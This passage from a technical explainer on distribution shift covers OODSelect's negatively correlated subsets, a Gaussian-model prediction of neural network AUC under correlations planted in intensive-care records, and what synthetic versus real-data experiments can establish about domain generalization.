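| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for all the test images and −0.60 for the 55,000 selected ones. In random subsets, it stayed strongly positive. Selecting the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP features, did not reveal the negative correlations either. The results were weaker but qualitatively the same when the models used for selection came from a different network family than the models used for testing.

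Choosing examples by their outcome weakens this evidence. Testing with separate models shows that the pattern is not specific to the models used for selection. But both steps use the same examples, so the test does not show that a new sample of patients would contain a similar group.

A subset with a negative correlation can also be large even if better models do worse on few of its images, because correlation does not measure the size of an effect. Suppose all models classify the same 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and better models do better on another 200 but worse on the last 100. The 700 and the 100 together form a subset of 80% of the images with a perfectly negative correlation, although better models do worse on only 10% of all images. The 77% for chest X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom a better model does worse.

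Wrong labels can also produce a negative correlation, even without an environment-dependent feature. In a two-class task, a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a wrong label 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time agrees with it 30% of the time. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the examples that models most often misclassify, and take this as evidence that OODSelect does not simply collect noisy labels. This check is not decisive, because the most misclassified examples may include both mislabelled images, on which better models score lower, and difficult images with correct labels, on which they score higher.

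The method is more convincing as a source of hypotheses to test on new data. On the chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) and with an enlarged central chest region. Researchers could check this on new patients with those diagnoses, chosen without looking at any model's predictions. Other datasets, such as the tissue images, include too little information about each example to describe the selected group.

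### Planting a correlation in hospital records

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) created a partly artificial shift by adding an environment-dependent feature to real data. They used the intensive-care records of 30,680 US patients to predict who would die in hospital. They trained a neural network on patients from three regions and tested it on patients from the South.

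Without any planted feature, the network's AUC in the South was 0.879. A network trained on the South's own patients reached 0.852, so moving to a new region caused no measurable loss in AUC. The researchers then added a copy of the label that was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time on average in training but only 10% of the time in the South. In another version, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the patient's admission weight. The mean of the noise depended on the label. In training it averaged +β for one label and −β for the other, and in the South the signs were reversed and β was 1. A spread δ set how far the training regions' values lay above and below β.

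This second version is the Gaussian classification model with real medical records in place of the invariant feature, so the earlier formulas can predict the result. The prediction treats the records as one Gaussian feature with an AUC of 0.879, which requires class means of ±0.83. It also assumes that admission weight has a variance of 1 and that the three regions count equally. The ratio of the pooled weight on the records to that on the altered feature is then 0.83 to β/(1.25 + ⅔δ²). For the label copy, the prediction adds the copy's average log-odds in training to those of the records.

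| Planted feature in training | AUC of ERM | Predicted AUC | Best of seven alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label copy, right 90% of the time | 0.305 | 0.36 | 0.400 |
| Label copy, right 70% of the time | 0.694 | 0.71 | 0.726 |
| Label copy, right 50% of the time | 0.865 | 0.88 | 0.872 |
| Gaussian, β = 1, δ = 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.49 | 0.440 |
| Gaussian, β = 1, δ = 1 | 0.556 | 0.59 | 0.655 |
| Gaussian, β = 2, δ = 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.28 | 0.234 |
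| Gaussian, β = 2, δ = 1 | 0.244 | 0.36 | 0.281 |

The predictions rank the cases correctly but are too high by 0.01 to 0.12. The network apparently relied on the planted feature somewhat more than a pooled linear rule would. (Zhang and colleagues give δ as 0.1 and 0.5 when describing the experiment but 0.5 and 1 when reporting the results. The predictions use the second pair.) The agreement suggests that the mechanism in the Gaussian model also operates in a neural network trained on real records. In this mechanism, ERM relies on the feature according to its average link to the label, and variation between environments reduces that reliance.

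Zhang and colleagues stress that alternatives to ERM helped significantly only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then did far worse than a network that never saw the planted feature. ERM ranked patients worse than chance only when the correlation was stronger. But a planted copy of the label that was right only 70% of the time also lowered ERM's AUC from 0.879 to 0.694.

A small amount of information about the shift helped more than any alternative method. In the experiment with the strongest label copy, Zhang and colleagues also chose the network's settings using a fifth group of patients, for whom the copy matched the true label half the time. This raised ERM's AUC in the South from 0.305 to 0.678.

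The planted shifts show what happens if a correlation reverses, but the researchers chose how strong the reversal was. The same study gives some evidence about natural shifts. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, a network trained on American X-rays had an AUC of 0.718 for pneumonia, compared with 0.841 for a network trained at the Spanish hospital. Averaged over eight diagnoses, the AUCs were closer, at 0.862 and 0.894. The loss from changing hospitals ranged from nothing to a substantial amount, depending on the task.

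### When pretraining has already covered the test environment

The Gaussian experiments keep the test environment out of training entirely. This is hard to guarantee with real images, because most networks start from weights learned on a large collection of other pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for example, fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On PACS, ERM was 97.8% accurate when photographs were the style left out of fine-tuning, but only 88.1% for art paintings, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. Photographs may simply be easier to classify, but the networks had also learned from ImageNet's photographs.

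*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes that researchers either train from scratch or use pretraining without labels, and that they test on several environments. Small datasets such as PACS, however, have too few images to train a large network well from scratch.

Pretraining does not always change the relation between the two accuracies. In *Accuracy on the Line*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks were more accurate on the satellite images and on CIFAR-10.2, but stayed on the same lines as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife cameras they followed a different line. One conjecture is that networks learn something about new viewpoints from ImageNet's varied camera angles that they cannot learn from the wildlife cameras, whereas every satellite image has the same overhead view.

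Networks used without fine-tuning can help distinguish a harder task from a failure to transfer. If a network was trained on ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10, its training should not give it an advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test set over the reproduction. Such networks still lost accuracy on the reproduction, but less than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. The reproduction thus appears to be harder for current methods, and training on CIFAR-10 accounts for another part of the loss.

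Pretrained models also did not show the failures that OODSelect finds. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models without further training, the correlations on the selected subsets were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness. Neither set of images was the models' training distribution in the usual sense, and since many of the datasets are public, the models may have trained on all of them. If so, these results do not show how pooled ERM performs when the reversed environment is absent from the training data.

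### What a controlled experiment can establish

An experiment with synthetic data can establish a mechanism because the experimenter can change one cause without changing the others. For example, raising the variance of the training means while holding their average fixed lowers the weight on the environment-dependent feature, and only the change in variance could be responsible. In natural environments, the average, the variance and the image quality tend to change together.

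The experiments also refute the general claim that the size of the change in the mean determines the loss of accuracy by itself. Moving to m = −1 and moving to m = 3 have opposite effects, and this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim, however much real data is consistent with it.

A synthetic experiment cannot show how often reversals occur in practice or how large they are, and the choice of classifier depends on both. The model gives a threshold, such as the 22% probability of a reversal in the worked example, but only data about real environments can show whether a given application is above or below it.

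Synthetic data also cannot show that real features separate into an invariant group and a changing one, because the experimenter builds that division into the model. Real features may be only partly reliable, or may stand in for a cause that nobody recorded. Some are invisible to people. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that no one has been able to identify.

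Methods that work on artificial shifts may also fail on natural ones. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared ways of predicting a network's accuracy on shifted data. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts.

Measurements on real data could fill in the quantities that the Gaussian model takes as given:

| Quantity in the model | Measurement on real data |
|---|---|
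| Average m̄ and variance v of the feature's training strength | How strongly a named feature, such as a chest tube, predicts the label in each training environment |
| Its strength m at test time | The same measurement on a labelled sample from the new environment |
| The classifier's weight on the feature | The change in its answers when an editor adds or removes the feature and leaves the rest of the image alone |
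| In-environment optimum | Accuracy of a classifier trained on ample data from the new environment |
| How often m reverses | The same strength measured in a random sample of the environments where people use the classifier |

Some studies have made parts of these measurements. Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks in the new environment, which gives an estimate of how much accuracy the learned rule loses by failing to transfer. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework that splits the error in a new environment into components, to distinguish methods that have the same accuracy but different faults.

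*NICO++* (2023) estimates covariate shift and concept shift for nine image datasets, including PACS, VLCS and the wildlife cameras. These estimates alone do not show whether a particular feature's link to the label has reversed, because swapped backgrounds can count as pure covariate shift. To detect that reversal, researchers have to identify the background as a feature and measure its link to the label in both the training and test environments.

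The frequency of reversals is the hardest quantity to measure, because it requires a list of the environments where people will use the classifier and labelled data from a random selection of them. For a diagnostic program, this could mean choosing hospitals at random from all those that plan to buy it and labelling enough scans at each to estimate m. If none of 50 hospitals showed a reversal, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.
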